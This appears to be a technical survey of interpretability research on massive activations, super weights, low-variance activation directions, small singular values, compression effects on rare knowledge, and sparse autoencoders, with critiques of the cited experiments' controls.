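Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, argues that models need something like massive activations. Vemula split the residual stream into a scratch stream, which layers can overwrite, and a protected stream, which layers can only add to and from which the model reads its prediction. Outliers still appeared in the protected stream of a model with 290 million parameters, which is evidence against the idea that they exist only because one stream has to serve as both workspace and answer. One coordinate's average size was 7 times the median coordinate's, and it was 3.4 times as large on the start token as on tokens overall. A stronger penalty for writing to the protected stream raised the start-token ratio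 to 4.7, and the same coordinate was the largest in 96% of layers, up from 58%.

This is weak evidence that the outlier is necessary. The protected stream gets its contents from the scratch stream through a map that starts training as an exact copy, and the outlier is on the same coordinate in both, so the model may have just copied it across. The ordinary model had a larger outlier, at 28 times the median, but it was no stronger on the start token than elsewhere, so it was an outlier dimension rather than a massive activation. A third model, which normalised its queries and keys, had a ratio of 6.8 and no concentration on the start token, with about the same perplexity.

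### Super weights

In some models a single weight causes much of the spike. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports one in an early MLP of Llama-7B. Removing it raised perplexity on WikiText from 5.67 to 1,211 and cut average accuracy on seven tasks from 70% to 35%. Removing 7,000 other outlying weights, some of them larger, raised perplexity only to 6.08 and left accuracy at 69%.

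The super weight acts partly through the massive activation. Removing the weight from Llama-7B shrank the spike by 75%. In Llama 2 7B, the super weight writes to coordinate 2,533 in the second layer, one of the two coordinates where An and colleagues found that model's spikes. But when Yu and colleagues removed the weight from Llama-7B and restored the spike, they recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy. The weight also affects the spike's coordinate on all the other tokens.

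Removing the super weight harms the prediction of less common words most. Without it, Llama-7B made "the" about twice as likely as usual, full stops five times and commas ten times. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81%. With the super weight removed, the most likely next word was "the", at 9%. The model needs the super weight to use its information about winter, even though that information isn't stored there.

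Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models whose super weight coordinates were known. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024. In five other models they removed the largest weights instead, with no measurable effect. Those models may still have super weights, since the original method identifies them by the spike they create, not by their size. The result shows that a weight's size is a poor predictor of its importance.

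They also tried to teach OLMo-1B a multiple-choice science test by training only its largest weights, which they treated as super weights. Accuracy fell from 61% to about 25%, the level of guessing, whether they trained 100 weights or 8,192. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices raised accuracy to 64%. The largest weights seem to be a bad place to store new knowledge, even though the model depends on at least some of them.

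One result from Raman and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the other findings. In Llama 2 13B, they deleted the large inputs that the MLP's final matrix turns into the spike. This should prevent the spike, just as deleting a super weight does, yet perplexity rose only from 4.355 to 4.371. Deleting the spike itself, one step later in the computation, raised perplexity to 1.3 million. The reason for the difference is unclear.

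### Outlier dimensions and frequent words

The outlier dimensions of the last layer affect word frequency in the opposite direction. Macocco and colleagues set them to zero and had each model predict the next token in 50,000 texts. In Pythia-12B, zeroing 36 of the 5,120 dimensions cut accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3%, while zeroing 36 random dimensions had almost no effect. But without the outlier dimensions, the model predicted 11,116 different tokens instead of 7,504. When they kept only the 36 outlier dimensions, it predicted 195 different tokens and chose "the" 15,272 times.

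These outlier dimensions raise the scores of frequent tokens. In Pythia-12B, they add about 5 points to the score of "the". Each point multiplies a token's odds by about 2.7, so 5 points multiply them by about 150. Macocco and colleagues checked whether the boost disappears when "the" would be wrong, using contexts where the model correctly or incorrectly predicted the less common word "States". The boost remained, but the other 5,084 coordinates together raised the score of "States" relative to "the" by more.

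Evidence for a rare token therefore has to come from the ordinary coordinates, and it has to be strong enough to overcome a constant bias towards common words. In Pythia-12B, the coordinates with the largest activations carry that bias, so keeping only those coordinates would remove the evidence for rare tokens.

Five of the eight models behaved this way. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, deleting the outlier dimensions lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point, and their net contribution to the scores was close to zero. In StableLM-12B, deleting them lowered accuracy by 19 points, but the model then predicted fewer different tokens rather than more. So an outlier dimension can be large without favouring frequent words, or without having much effect.

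### How one direction comes to hold most of the variance

Energy depends on squared values, so one huge value can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. Suppose a passage has 100 tokens with 4,096 coordinates each, all of size 1 except for one coordinate of the first token, which is 2,000. That coordinate contributes 4 million to the sum of squares, while all the others together contribute about 410,000.

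Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a general version. Let c be the squared length of the first token divided by the summed squared lengths of the others, and let α, between 0 and 1, be the share of the others' energy that lies along the first token's direction. Then

energy share of the top direction ≥ (c + α) / (c + 1)

In the example, c is about 9.9, so the top direction holds at least 91% of the energy even if α is zero. This minimum drops to about 49% if the same spike occurs in a passage of 1,000 tokens instead of 100.

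The theorem concerns energy computed without subtracting the mean activation. Subtracting the mean would hardly reduce a massive activation, because it appears on too few tokens to contribute much to the mean. But an outlier dimension that barely varies between tokens would rank high by energy and low by variance.

In trained models, the bound is nearly exact. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the largest singular value of the activation matrix nearly equals the length of the start token's activation vector alone. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prevented the start token's activation from spiking in Llama 3 8B, the energy spread over more directions.

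Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, found that very few principal components explained 90 to 95% of the variance in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. This coincided with outlier activations, which reached about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A linear classifier could still read grammatical features such as tense and number from the activations for English words, with about 90 to 100% accuracy at nearly every layer. The concentration of variance therefore hadn't removed this information, though the classifier's accuracy doesn't show which directions the model itself uses.

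High-energy directions therefore often have nearly constant activations. They can be vital to the model, as the zeroing experiments show, and still carry very little information about the text. A rule that protects 90% of the energy could even protect only a single direction, as in the 100-token example.

The choice of tokens can greatly change both the largest activations measured and each coordinate's measured share of the energy. Li and Subramani report maximum activations of only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, whereas Raman and colleagues found values of about 300 on the first token of the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. The results probably differ because Li and Subramani collected activations at selected words within sentences, which would have missed most first tokens. In the 100-token example, dropping the first token raises the energy share of every ordinary coordinate about elevenfold.

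## What low-variance activation directions carry

A massive activation can give one direction most of a layer's variance while carrying almost no information about the text, so much of what the model represents about the text must lie in directions with far less variance. Several experiments show that models use these low-variance directions. The experiments provide less evidence about how much each direction matters, and none tests for dangerous knowledge.

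### Keeping only the high-variance directions

Salfati ran PCA on the residual stream of GPT-2, using text from Wikipedia. After block 3 (a block is one layer, with its attention and MLP), two of the 768 directions held 90% of the variance. Salfati then projected the activations in blocks 3 to 8 onto the top directions, which deletes everything outside them, and measured perplexity on other text:

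| Directions kept | Variance kept | Perplexity | Added loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 | 4.29 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 | 2.41 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 | 1.13 |
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 | 0 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the last column is ln(perplexity/47). Deleting the 512 lowest-variance directions, which together account for a thousandth of the variance, tripled the perplexity.

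Variance percentages for GPT-2, such as Salfati's "95% of the variance", are misleading because most of the variance comes from a spike in activations at the first token of each text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that the top component in GPT-2's middle layer holds 96.7% of the variance over all tokens, but only 3.9% when the first position is excluded.

We can roughly correct for this by assuming that the top two directions, which hold 90% of the variance, describe only the first position. The other tokens then account for the remaining 10%, of which eight directions keep about half, 64 keep about 90% and 256 keep about 99%. If so, the collapse to 3,441 is unsurprising, since the projection removed about half of the variance among ordinary tokens. The result with 256 directions is still striking, because removing about 1% of that variance raised the loss by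 1.13.

### Missing comparisons

Salfati reports no control that uses random directions in place of the minor ones. Deleting a subspace nearly always does some damage, because features overlap and any large set of directions contains parts of many features. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) makes this point about its own experiments and describes two controls, which delete a random subspace with either the same number of dimensions or the same share of the activations' energy.

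The two controls would probably lead to opposite conclusions about GPT-2. To match the number of dimensions, we would keep 256 random directions instead of the top 256. These would retain about a third of each token's variance, and perplexity would probably be well above 145. High-variance directions therefore likely matter more, on average, than low-variance ones.

A random direction holds on average 1/768 of the total variance, so about 38 random directions would hold 5%, the same share as the 760 directions that Salfati deleted in the harshest test. Deleting 38 random directions would leave 95% of the space intact and probably do much less damage than deleting those 760, so the low-variance directions are likely to matter more per unit of variance.

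A further control would apply the projection to one block at a time, because damage in one block changes the input to the next and can compound. In Salfati's other experiments, replacing the final block of Mistral 7B with a linear map raised perplexity by 1.71, whereas replacing five blocks in sequence raised it by 151. Some of the damage in the table may come from this compounding rather than from the information lost at any one block.

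Other researchers have deleted high-variance directions and found that a few matter a great deal. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examines induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier, such as predicting "Okafor" after "Mr" when the text has already mentioned "Mr Okafor". Deleting the top two principal components throughout Pythia-6.9B removed 84.5% of this ability, while deleting two random directions had little or no effect. Massive activations may explain part of this, since the top component of the model's middle layer holds about 96% of the variance, and removing it could disrupt attention.

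They can't easily explain a similar result in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, which measures variance across prompts at each prompt's last token. Disturbing the 2 to 12 directions with the most variance, excluding the predicted token's direction, changed the output immediately and often changed which task the model was doing. Disturbing the next 4 to 16 changed the output some tokens later. The low-variance remainder was also essential, but it consists of thousands of directions, each only weakly aligned with the next token's score.

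The title of Salfati's paper, "variance is not importance", is right in the sense that directions accounting for a small share of variance can support a large share of performance. This does not mean that high-variance directions are unimportant.

### Variance and sensitivity

Salfati's formula, importance = variance × sensitivity, has a reasonable basis. If we change an activation by a small amount δ along a direction, the loss changes by approximately

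change in loss ≈ gδ + ½hδ²

where g is the slope of the loss along that direction and h is its curvature, which measures how fast the slope changes. Removing a component of size z means setting δ = −z. If h is about the same for every token, the second term averages to half the curvature times the mean of z². For centred activations, that mean is the variance. The formula leaves out the slope term and becomes unreliable for large changes, such as deleting hundreds of directions at once.

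Salfati found roughly equal sensitivity along all the principal components. Under the formula, the high-variance components would then have most of the importance, but Salfati infers that importance "is therefore distributed broadly".

The conclusion may still hold because of the first-token effect. Among GPT-2's other tokens, variance is spread over many directions, so equal sensitivity would spread importance over many directions too. This argument wouldn't apply to every model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that leaving out the first position lowers the top component's share of variance from 96.6% to 2.9% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 99.9% to 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

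Sensitivity may not be uniform either. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, studied steering, in which a developer adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make its answers more positive. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they calculated how the loss on a chosen next token curves as the added vector changes. Across 36 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, the largest curvature they found was between 50 and 3,727 times the smallest. These ratios are approximate because the algorithm finds smaller minimum values the longer it runs.

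The two findings are compatible if the variance axes are unrelated to the curvature axes. Like variance, the curvature along any direction is a weighted average of the values along the axes, with squared cosines as the weights. If 15 of 768 curvature axes have a curvature of 100 and the rest have a curvature of 1, the average is about 2.9, and most randomly chosen directions would have a curvature between 2 and 4. Someone who tested only principal components could then find similar sensitivity in all of them and miss the 15 sharp directions.

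Azizi and colleagues checked the relation between variance and curvature directly in one late layer of Qwen2.5-7B. They matched the 15 directions of highest variance as closely as possible with the 15 of highest curvature, and the average cosine between the two sets was 0.077. Two random sets of that size would give about 0.055. High variance is therefore a poor guide to high sensitivity in that layer, but this doesn't mean low-variance directions are especially sensitive. Most high-curvature directions fall outside the top 15 by variance because nearly all of the 3,584 dimensions do.

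Salfati's comparison in Mistral 7B has the same limitation. Salfati used canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to find the 128 directions after block 15 that correlate best with the final block's output. These overlapped by 4% with the 128 directions of highest variance. If overlap means the average share of squared length in common, two random sets of 128 directions in 4,096 dimensions would overlap by 128/4,096, or 3.1%. The measured overlap is close to that, which suggests that a direction's variance is unrelated to how well it predicts the output, not that predictive directions avoid high variance.

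Even this is uncertain, because CCA rescales every direction to the same variance before comparing them, which gives high-variance directions no advantage. With 8,192 tokens and 4,096 coordinates on each side, CCA could also find nearly perfect correlations in pure noise. Salfati used ridge regularisation, a standard correction that reduces this problem by an unknown amount. The CCA directions did predict the final block 23% better than the same number of high-variance directions, which supports the study.

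Azizi and colleagues provide better evidence that a small share of energy can have a large effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sharp directions held 2.6% of a steering vector's squared length. Removing that part cut the vector's effect on next-token probabilities, measured by KL divergence, to between a quarter and a third of its original size. But the researchers added the steering vector at three times its normal strength, so natural activations along those directions might matter less.

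### A learned computation with little variance

Nobody knows everything a language model computes, so it is hard to say what a deleted direction was for. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) avoided this problem by training small networks to answer two yes-or-no questions about 32 binary inputs. The easy question was whether one particular input was 1, and the hard question was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned to answer both perfectly on new examples.

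In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a network that answered an easy question and a hard one. Both answers were read out linearly from the last hidden layer, yet the easy answer accounted for over 50% of the variance there and the hard one for about 5%. When the researchers kept only the top two principal components, the network still answered the easy question perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to beat chance. Removing the top components damaged the easy answer more than the hard one.

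The low-variance signal controlled the output. By shifting the activations along the direction that separated "odd" from "even", Lampinen and colleagues could flip every answer to the hard question without changing any answer to the easy one. Flipping these answers took a smaller shift than flipping the easy ones, because the "odd" and "even" activations were closer together.

The hard feature had less variance partly because the network learned it later, and training on it first narrowed the difference. A network can also compute whether a sum is odd in several ways, and mixing them spreads the feature over more directions. But some image networks gave more variance to shape than to colour, although they learned colour first, so low variance is not a reliable sign that a feature is complex.

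In one of these experiments, features present in 10% of examples accounted for less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%, although the networks learned both perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this is because the common features received more training updates. But part of the gap follows from how variance is calculated. An on-off feature that appears in a fraction p of examples, with size a when present, has variance p(1 − p)a², which is 0.25a² at 50% and 0.09a² at 10%. Even if the network represented both features at the same size, the common one would have 2.8 times the variance.

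### Directions the output barely reads

Some directions have almost no direct effect on the model's prediction but still influence it. The unembedding, or language-model head, which scores the tokens, multiplies some directions by nearly zero. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) reports about a dozen such directions out of 768 in the smallest GPT-2. A few neurons in the last layer write almost exclusively to these directions, with unusually large weights.

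These neurons act through the final normalisation, which divides the activation by its overall size. Suppose two candidate tokens would receive scores of 6 and 3, making the odds between them e³, or about 20 to 1. If a neuron doubles the activation's size by adding to a direction that doesn't directly affect the scores, normalisation halves the scores to 3 and 1.5, and the odds fall to about 4.5 to 1. The model still prefers the same token, but with less confidence.

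Stolfo and colleagues tested this by fixing each neuron at its average value, once with the normalisation allowed to change as a result and once with it held constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the effect on the loss was about the same both times. For the six confidence neurons, the effect was much smaller when the normalisation was held constant. They also found similar neurons in models up to Llama 2 7B. In repeated text, these neurons lower the model's confidence that the repetition will continue, which limits the loss when it doesn't.

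In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) studied the 5% of directions that the unembedding matrix weights least in Llama 2 models (256 of 5,120 in the 13B model) and called activity along them "dark signals". Cancedda compared removing dark signals with removing random directions, a control that Salfati's experiment lacks. In roughly the first half of the layers, removing dark signals increased the loss more.

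Deleting the dark directions sharply raised the loss because it removed the first token's spike, which creates the attention sink and lies almost entirely in those directions. Cancedda then swapped the dark signals between different texts instead of deleting them. This scrambled the signals on every token except the first, which is the same in every text. The sharp rise in loss disappeared, which shows that the model relied on these directions mainly for the constant vector on the first token.

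Cancedda removed 25% of all directions after layer 12, choosing ones that the unembedding reads weakly but keeping the dark directions, which are the weakest 5%. The loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74, or from 11.8 to 15.5 in perplexity.

However, both studies concern directions with little direct effect on the output, not directions with low variance. The confidence neurons have large weights, and the dark signals on the first token are very large. The findings show that measuring a direction's direct effect on token scores can miss what it does through normalisation or attention.

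### Common work and rare knowledge

This evidence best supports the first of the three claims in the title question, that low-energy directions carry real information. Lampinen and colleagues show this in a network where the correct computation is known, and Salfati's results make it very likely in GPT-2. The second claim, that these directions carry more information per unit of energy than high-energy ones, is probably also true of GPT-2's minor components taken together, but it has yet to be tested with the variance-matched control.

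None of these experiments tests the third claim, that low-energy directions are especially rich in dangerous content. Salfati measured perplexity on ordinary text, where rare knowledge has almost no influence. Suppose a model forgot everything about an obscure subject that matters for one token in 10,000, and its loss on each of those tokens rose by 10, a huge amount. Its average loss would rise by 0.001, and its perplexity would go from 47 to 47.05. Salfati's deletions raised the average loss by 1.13 to 4.29, so they must have damaged things the model does all the time, such as grammar and tracking the topic.

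The evaluation was probably too small to include the rarest features. If its 16 samples were 256 tokens long, like those Salfati used to fit the directions, a feature that fires on one token in a million had a 0.4% chance of appearing.

Low-variance directions may matter more on unusual inputs. Dan Friedman and others simplified a transformer by keeping only the top principal components of the vectors that its attention heads compare. The simplified model behaved correctly on inputs like those it was trained on but failed on harder ones. Lampinen and colleagues, who cite these experiments, suggest that the harder cases rely on complex features with little variance. If they are right, a developer who checks a simplified model only on typical text could overlook the loss of abilities needed in difficult cases, whether those abilities are dangerous or not.

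## What small singular values of the weights carry

A weight matrix scales inputs along a singular direction by the same factor however often they occur, so a small singular value doesn't mean that the direction is rarely used.

Researchers usually test a singular value s by setting it to zero, which changes the matrix's output by

mean squared change = s² × (activation energy along the input direction)

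A direction that is active on one token in a million has very little activation energy, so deleting its singular value hardly changes the output on average. Damage on ordinary text therefore comes almost entirely from frequently used directions, even when an experiment deletes only small singular values.

### Small values that training has shaped

A network starts training with random weights, so one way to find what it has learned is to look for singular values that a random matrix wouldn't have. Staats and colleagues used the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes large matrices of independent random entries. If the entries have standard deviation σ and the matrix has dimensions m and n, with n the larger, nearly all the singular values lie between

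σ√n × (1 − √(m/n)) and σ√n × (1 + √(m/n))

The MLP matrices in BERT and Pythia are four times longer on one side than the other, so √(m/n) is 1/2, and with random weights their singular values should lie between 0.5 and 1.5 times σ√n. Training has probably pushed down any value well below this range. In a square matrix the range starts at zero, so a tiny singular value is not evidence of learning.

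In Pythia-410M, Staats and colleagues found singular values below the lower edge of the random prediction in the up-projection, which expands the activation inside the MLP, and in the down-projection, which shrinks it. The matrices that produce attention's output stayed close to the prediction. In one middle layer, directions with large singular values had begun to line up with eigenvectors of the activation covariance after 1,000 training updates, while those with the smallest values in the down-projection did so only late in training.

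To test whether the model uses these directions, Staats and colleagues sorted each matrix's singular values by size into ten equal groups. They deleted one group at a time from every matrix of one type and measured perplexity on books. Deleting the largest tenth raised perplexity the most in every type of matrix. In the up- and down-projections, however, deleting the smallest tenth raised it more than deleting a middle tenth.

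This is good evidence that small singular values can matter more than their size suggests. In a random matrix of this shape, the smallest tenth of the values lie between about 0.5 and 0.63 times σ√n, and the middle ones are close to σ√n. Deleting the smallest tenth therefore removes only about a third as much squared weight as deleting a middle tenth. But perplexity on books is a poor measure of rare knowledge, for the reason given above. The smallest values may matter because activations along those directions are large and common, and the trained matrix scales them down.

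Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SMoA*, later repeated the overlap measurement on Llama-2-7B and concluded that the "spectral tail" carries information. Their tail consists of values outside the random range, including the very large ones, so the finding doesn't single out small singular values or confirm the earlier result.

### Before and after fine-tuning

Staats and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. When they deleted the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning, accuracy stayed within the normal variation between training runs, but it fell sharply when they deleted the smallest tenth after fine-tuning. They concluded that fine-tuning works mainly through small singular values, which become important only after fine-tuning.

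The experiment doesn't establish this, because only the model that lost the directions before fine-tuning was trained after the deletion. That training can repair the damage or compensate for it, so the small values could have been as important before fine-tuning as after. A better test would measure how much fine-tuning changed each group of directions, or give both models the same training after the deletion.

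The fine-tuning explanation was meant to resolve a disagreement with *The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023), which found that deleting small singular values can improve a model. Its method, LASER, keeps only the largest singular values of one weight matrix. On CounterFact, a set of questions about facts such as a person's mother tongue, the best single deletion raised the accuracy of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J from 13.1% to 24.0%. The gains came mostly from deletions in the MLPs of later layers, where LASER could often remove more than 90% of the singular values.

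Sharma and colleagues found that the improvement was largest for rare facts, those whose subject and answer appeared together in few of GPT-J's training documents. This contradicts the simple idea that large singular values carry common knowledge and small ones carry rare knowledge. At least in the matrices they edited, the large singular values were enough to produce the rare answers, and the small ones interfered.

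To see what the small singular values contributed, Sharma and colleagues deleted the large ones. On questions that LASER had corrected, the model then gave either a wrong answer of the right kind, such as the wrong language, or a common word like "the" or "of". The unedited model also tended to answer these questions with common words. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the matrix holds conflicting answers, which combine into a generic one.

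Part of the gain may come from the edit making common words less likely. "The" is often a reasonable way to continue a sentence, but CounterFact counts it as wrong, so making it less likely would raise accuracy even if the model's knowledge of the fact stayed the same. Consistent with this, perplexity on GPT-J's training data rose from 4.8 to 5.0 when Sharma and colleagues edited an MLP input matrix.

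The gains also varied a lot between models and tasks. On CounterFact, Llama 2 7B improved only from 35.6% to 37.6%. GPT-J rose from 70.9% to 97.5% at inferring gender from short biographies but slipped from 19.6% to 19.5% on HotPotQA, a harder set of questions. These are the best results from a search over layers, matrices and amounts of deletion for each task, so they don't show what a typical deletion does. The gains are real, though, because Sharma and colleagues chose the edit on a fifth of the questions and tested it on the rest.

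Staats and colleagues point out that Sharma and colleagues deleted small singular values without fine-tuning. An earlier study by Hsu and others, which found small values essential, fine-tuned its models first. The two results are consistent if small values matter mainly after fine-tuning. But the smallest values also mattered in Pythia, which had not been fine-tuned. The choice of layers seems to explain the disagreement better. Staats and colleagues deleted values from every layer at once, whereas Sharma and colleagues' method, LASER, searches for the one place where deletion helps. In their tests, deletion in GPT-J's early MLPs consistently did harm. Staats and Sharma also used different measures, but perplexity got worse in both studies.

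### The warning about alignment

Staats and colleagues warn that deleting small singular values from a model trained to be helpful and refuse harmful requests could erase that alignment. They extrapolate from BERT's answers to yes-or-no questions, and didn't test refusal or any model with safety training.

They also suggest that LASER might improve performance by removing alignment, since alignment training can make models worse at some tasks. This can't explain the largest gain on CounterFact, because GPT-J had no alignment training. The warning could still be right, but testing it requires measuring refusal before and after the deletion.

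### Deleting the largest values instead

Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, deleted the top 1% of singular directions. In Llama-3.1-8B they edited the query and key matrices, which determine where attention goes, in nine layers chosen from the weights alone. Each attention head there has about 128 directions and lost two of them. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 57.8% to 32.7%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by only 0.10. Random edits with a matching spectrum lowered GSM8K accuracy by 2.6 percentage points.

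The top directions hold a large share of each matrix's singular-value energy, so it isn't surprising that they matter. The small change in perplexity is more informative, because it means that removing high-energy directions can also take away an important ability without much effect on the model's average loss. A dangerous task that requires several steps of reasoning probably depends on the largest singular directions as well as on wherever the model stores the specialist facts.

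Fine-tuning didn't remove this dependence. The same kind of edit lowered the GSM8K score of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B from 79.1% to 55.6%, while a random edit lowered it only to 77.8%. Even if fine-tuning makes small singular values more important, the largest remain essential. Shihab and colleagues also deleted values from the bottom of the spectrum. They saw a small gain only when they enlarged the remaining values to compensate, and they don't attribute that gain to the deletion.

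### Loss curvature and memorised text

Singular values don't measure how often a model uses a direction or how much the loss depends on it. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, ranked directions by curvature, which reflects both. Curvature here describes how the loss responds to changes in the weights rather than in the activations. They estimated it from about 20 million tokens for the MLP matrices of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data.

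Their method, K-FAC, splits a matrix into components that each connect one input direction to one output direction. The curvature of a component is approximately

curvature = (activation energy along the input direction) × (mean squared gradient along the output direction)

The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. This measure resembles Salfati's formula, importance = variance × sensitivity, applied to weights. Because it averages over text, rarely used components score low even if they are vital when active.

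For this reason, Merullo and colleagues expected memorised passages to depend on low-curvature components. They collected passages from the training data for which the model, given 64 tokens, could reproduce the next 48. They then edited two of the three MLP matrices of layers 23 to 25, keeping the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total curvature and deleting the rest. They compared this with Balanced Subnet, an unlearning method that uses examples of the memorised text to find individual weights to delete.

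| OLMo-2 7B | Unedited | Low curvature deleted | Balanced Subnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages recited | 99.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% |
| Historical quotations recited | 99.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity | 19.0 | 22.8 | 23.6 |
| PopQA (facts from memory) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% |
| TriviaQA (facts from memory) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| TriviaQA with the article supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
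| GSM8K (mathematics) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| True-or-false logic | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |

Balanced Subnet, used as a control, raised perplexity slightly more than the curvature edit did but harmed performance on facts and mathematics much less. General degradation alone therefore doesn't explain the curvature edit's losses on those tasks. After the curvature edit, the model could still answer most TriviaQA questions when it had the article, which suggests that the edit damaged recall more than reading or reasoning.

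Accuracy fell most on rarer kinds of fact. It dropped by as much as 78% of its original level on the least common relations, such as who runs a company, but changed by a few points on common ones, such as a country's largest city. The frequency ranking is approximate because Merullo and colleagues inferred it from how an earlier OLMo model, trained on different data, represented each relation.

Low-curvature components matter for simple addition as well as for recalling obscure facts. On one GSM8K problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model either memorises sums or relies on narrow, precise directions to calculate them, but their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

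It would be hard to draw conclusions about dangerous knowledge from the subject scores. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, biology fell from 47.8% to 45.3% and chemistry from 16.3% to 12.0%. Chemistry's larger relative loss could come from its calculations, since mathematics and physics fell too. The results support a link between low curvature and rarity, but not danger, because none of the tests compared hazardous facts with equally rare harmless ones.

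Deleting small singular values gave similar results on memorised text. When Merullo and colleagues deleted them from one layer's MLP, recitation of training passages fell to 3.0% and of quotations to 17.5%, with a perplexity of 22.5. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the curvature edit worked better on quotations, leaving 27.7% intact, compared with 39.6% after deleting small singular values. Merullo and colleagues had searched for the layers and settings that suppressed recitation best, so these results don't show that small singular values hold memorised text throughout a model. They also expect that further training could bring some of the passages back.

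LASER made rare facts easier to recall, while the curvature edit made them harder to recall. The two studies ranked components differently and used different models, but the difference in their goals is probably the most important. Sharma and colleagues searched for and found deletions that improved answers to factual questions, while Merullo and colleagues searched for and found deletions that stopped recitation.

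### Whether compression harms rare knowledge first

Developers compress models by pruning, which deletes weights, or by quantisation, which rounds them. If rounding errors behave like random noise, they are about the same size in every direction, so they do the most relative damage where singular values are small. Compression is therefore an indirect test of what weak directions hold, and many people have already measured its effects.

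The suspicion that compressing a model harms rare cases first came from image recognition. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) found that pruned image classifiers kept almost all their overall accuracy but got worse on unusual examples. The affected images were also harder for people to classify, so rarity may not have been the only cause.

Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, asked 27 language models to define 429 rare English words, such as "dirge" and "pusillanimous", at several levels of quantisation, down to about 2.6 bits per weight. At the lowest precision available, every model with fewer than 2 billion parameters gave 20 to 67% fewer correct definitions than before, while most models above about 3 billion kept nearly all of theirs. The small models also lost more rare words than common ones in all eight cases, and the difference was statistically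 significant in six, so a general loss of the ability to define words doesn't fully explain the result.

The models could still use the words in sentences. One small model at low precision wrote that "dirge" was not an English word, but it also wrote a fluent sentence about taking "a dirge through Europe". Perplexity did not reliably show how many definitions a model had lost. It rose by 45% and 48% in two models, but one lost 3.6% of its definitions and the other lost 43.6%. At the usual setting of about 4 bits, every model with at least a billion parameters kept its rare definitions.

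Results for facts about people and things are more mixed. *ACE-Compression* (2026) found that models lost more of their knowledge of particular people and characters than of general academic subjects, especially after pruning, but the exams it used to test the two differ in more than rarity. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) compared popular and obscure facts within one dataset, PopQA, and found the opposite. Across 11 compression methods and three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, compressed models still knew more popular facts than obscure ones, but they had lost a larger fraction of the popular ones. Under one common type of pruning, the fraction of their original accuracy that models kept on obscure facts was 23 to 40 percentage points above the average for all facts.

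Guessing could produce this pattern even if rare knowledge is more fragile. Suppose a model answers 10% of obscure questions correctly, 6% by guessing a likely answer such as "politician" and 4% from knowledge. It answers 40% of popular questions correctly, 6% by guessing and 34% from knowledge. If compression destroys all of the obscure knowledge and half of the popular knowledge, accuracy falls to 6% on obscure questions, which is 60% of the original, and to 23% on popular ones, which is 57.5% of the original. Wu and colleagues don't correct for guessing in this comparison. The pattern was also less consistent on another dataset.

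In larger models, reasoning may fail before either kind of knowledge does. *UniComp* (2026) pruned Llama-3.1-8B with a method called Wanda, and the model kept 84% of its score on knowledge exams but only 40% on reasoning. Multiple-choice exams are easier than recalling an answer unaided, which may exaggerate the difference. Still, a developer couldn't rely on compression to remove only obscure hazardous knowledge, because mild compression might leave that knowledge in place and severe compression could destroy the model's reasoning first.

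## How sparse autoencoders find and miss rare features

The usual tool for finding the directions of individual features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds a model's activations from a few active entries, called latents, in a large dictionary. Deleting parts of a model can show that it has lost something rare, but not which direction represented it, and each PCA component mixes many features. SAEs have produced latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, Richard Feynman and errors in computer code. But their training favours common features, so rare features are underrepresented among the latents.

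### Equations and loss

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the standard equations. For an activation x, the value of latent i is

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

where eᵢ is the vector that the latent reads along and bᵢ is a constant. The SAE then rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where dᵢ is the latent's own direction, with length 1, and c is a constant vector. Training minimises the average over tokens of

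loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

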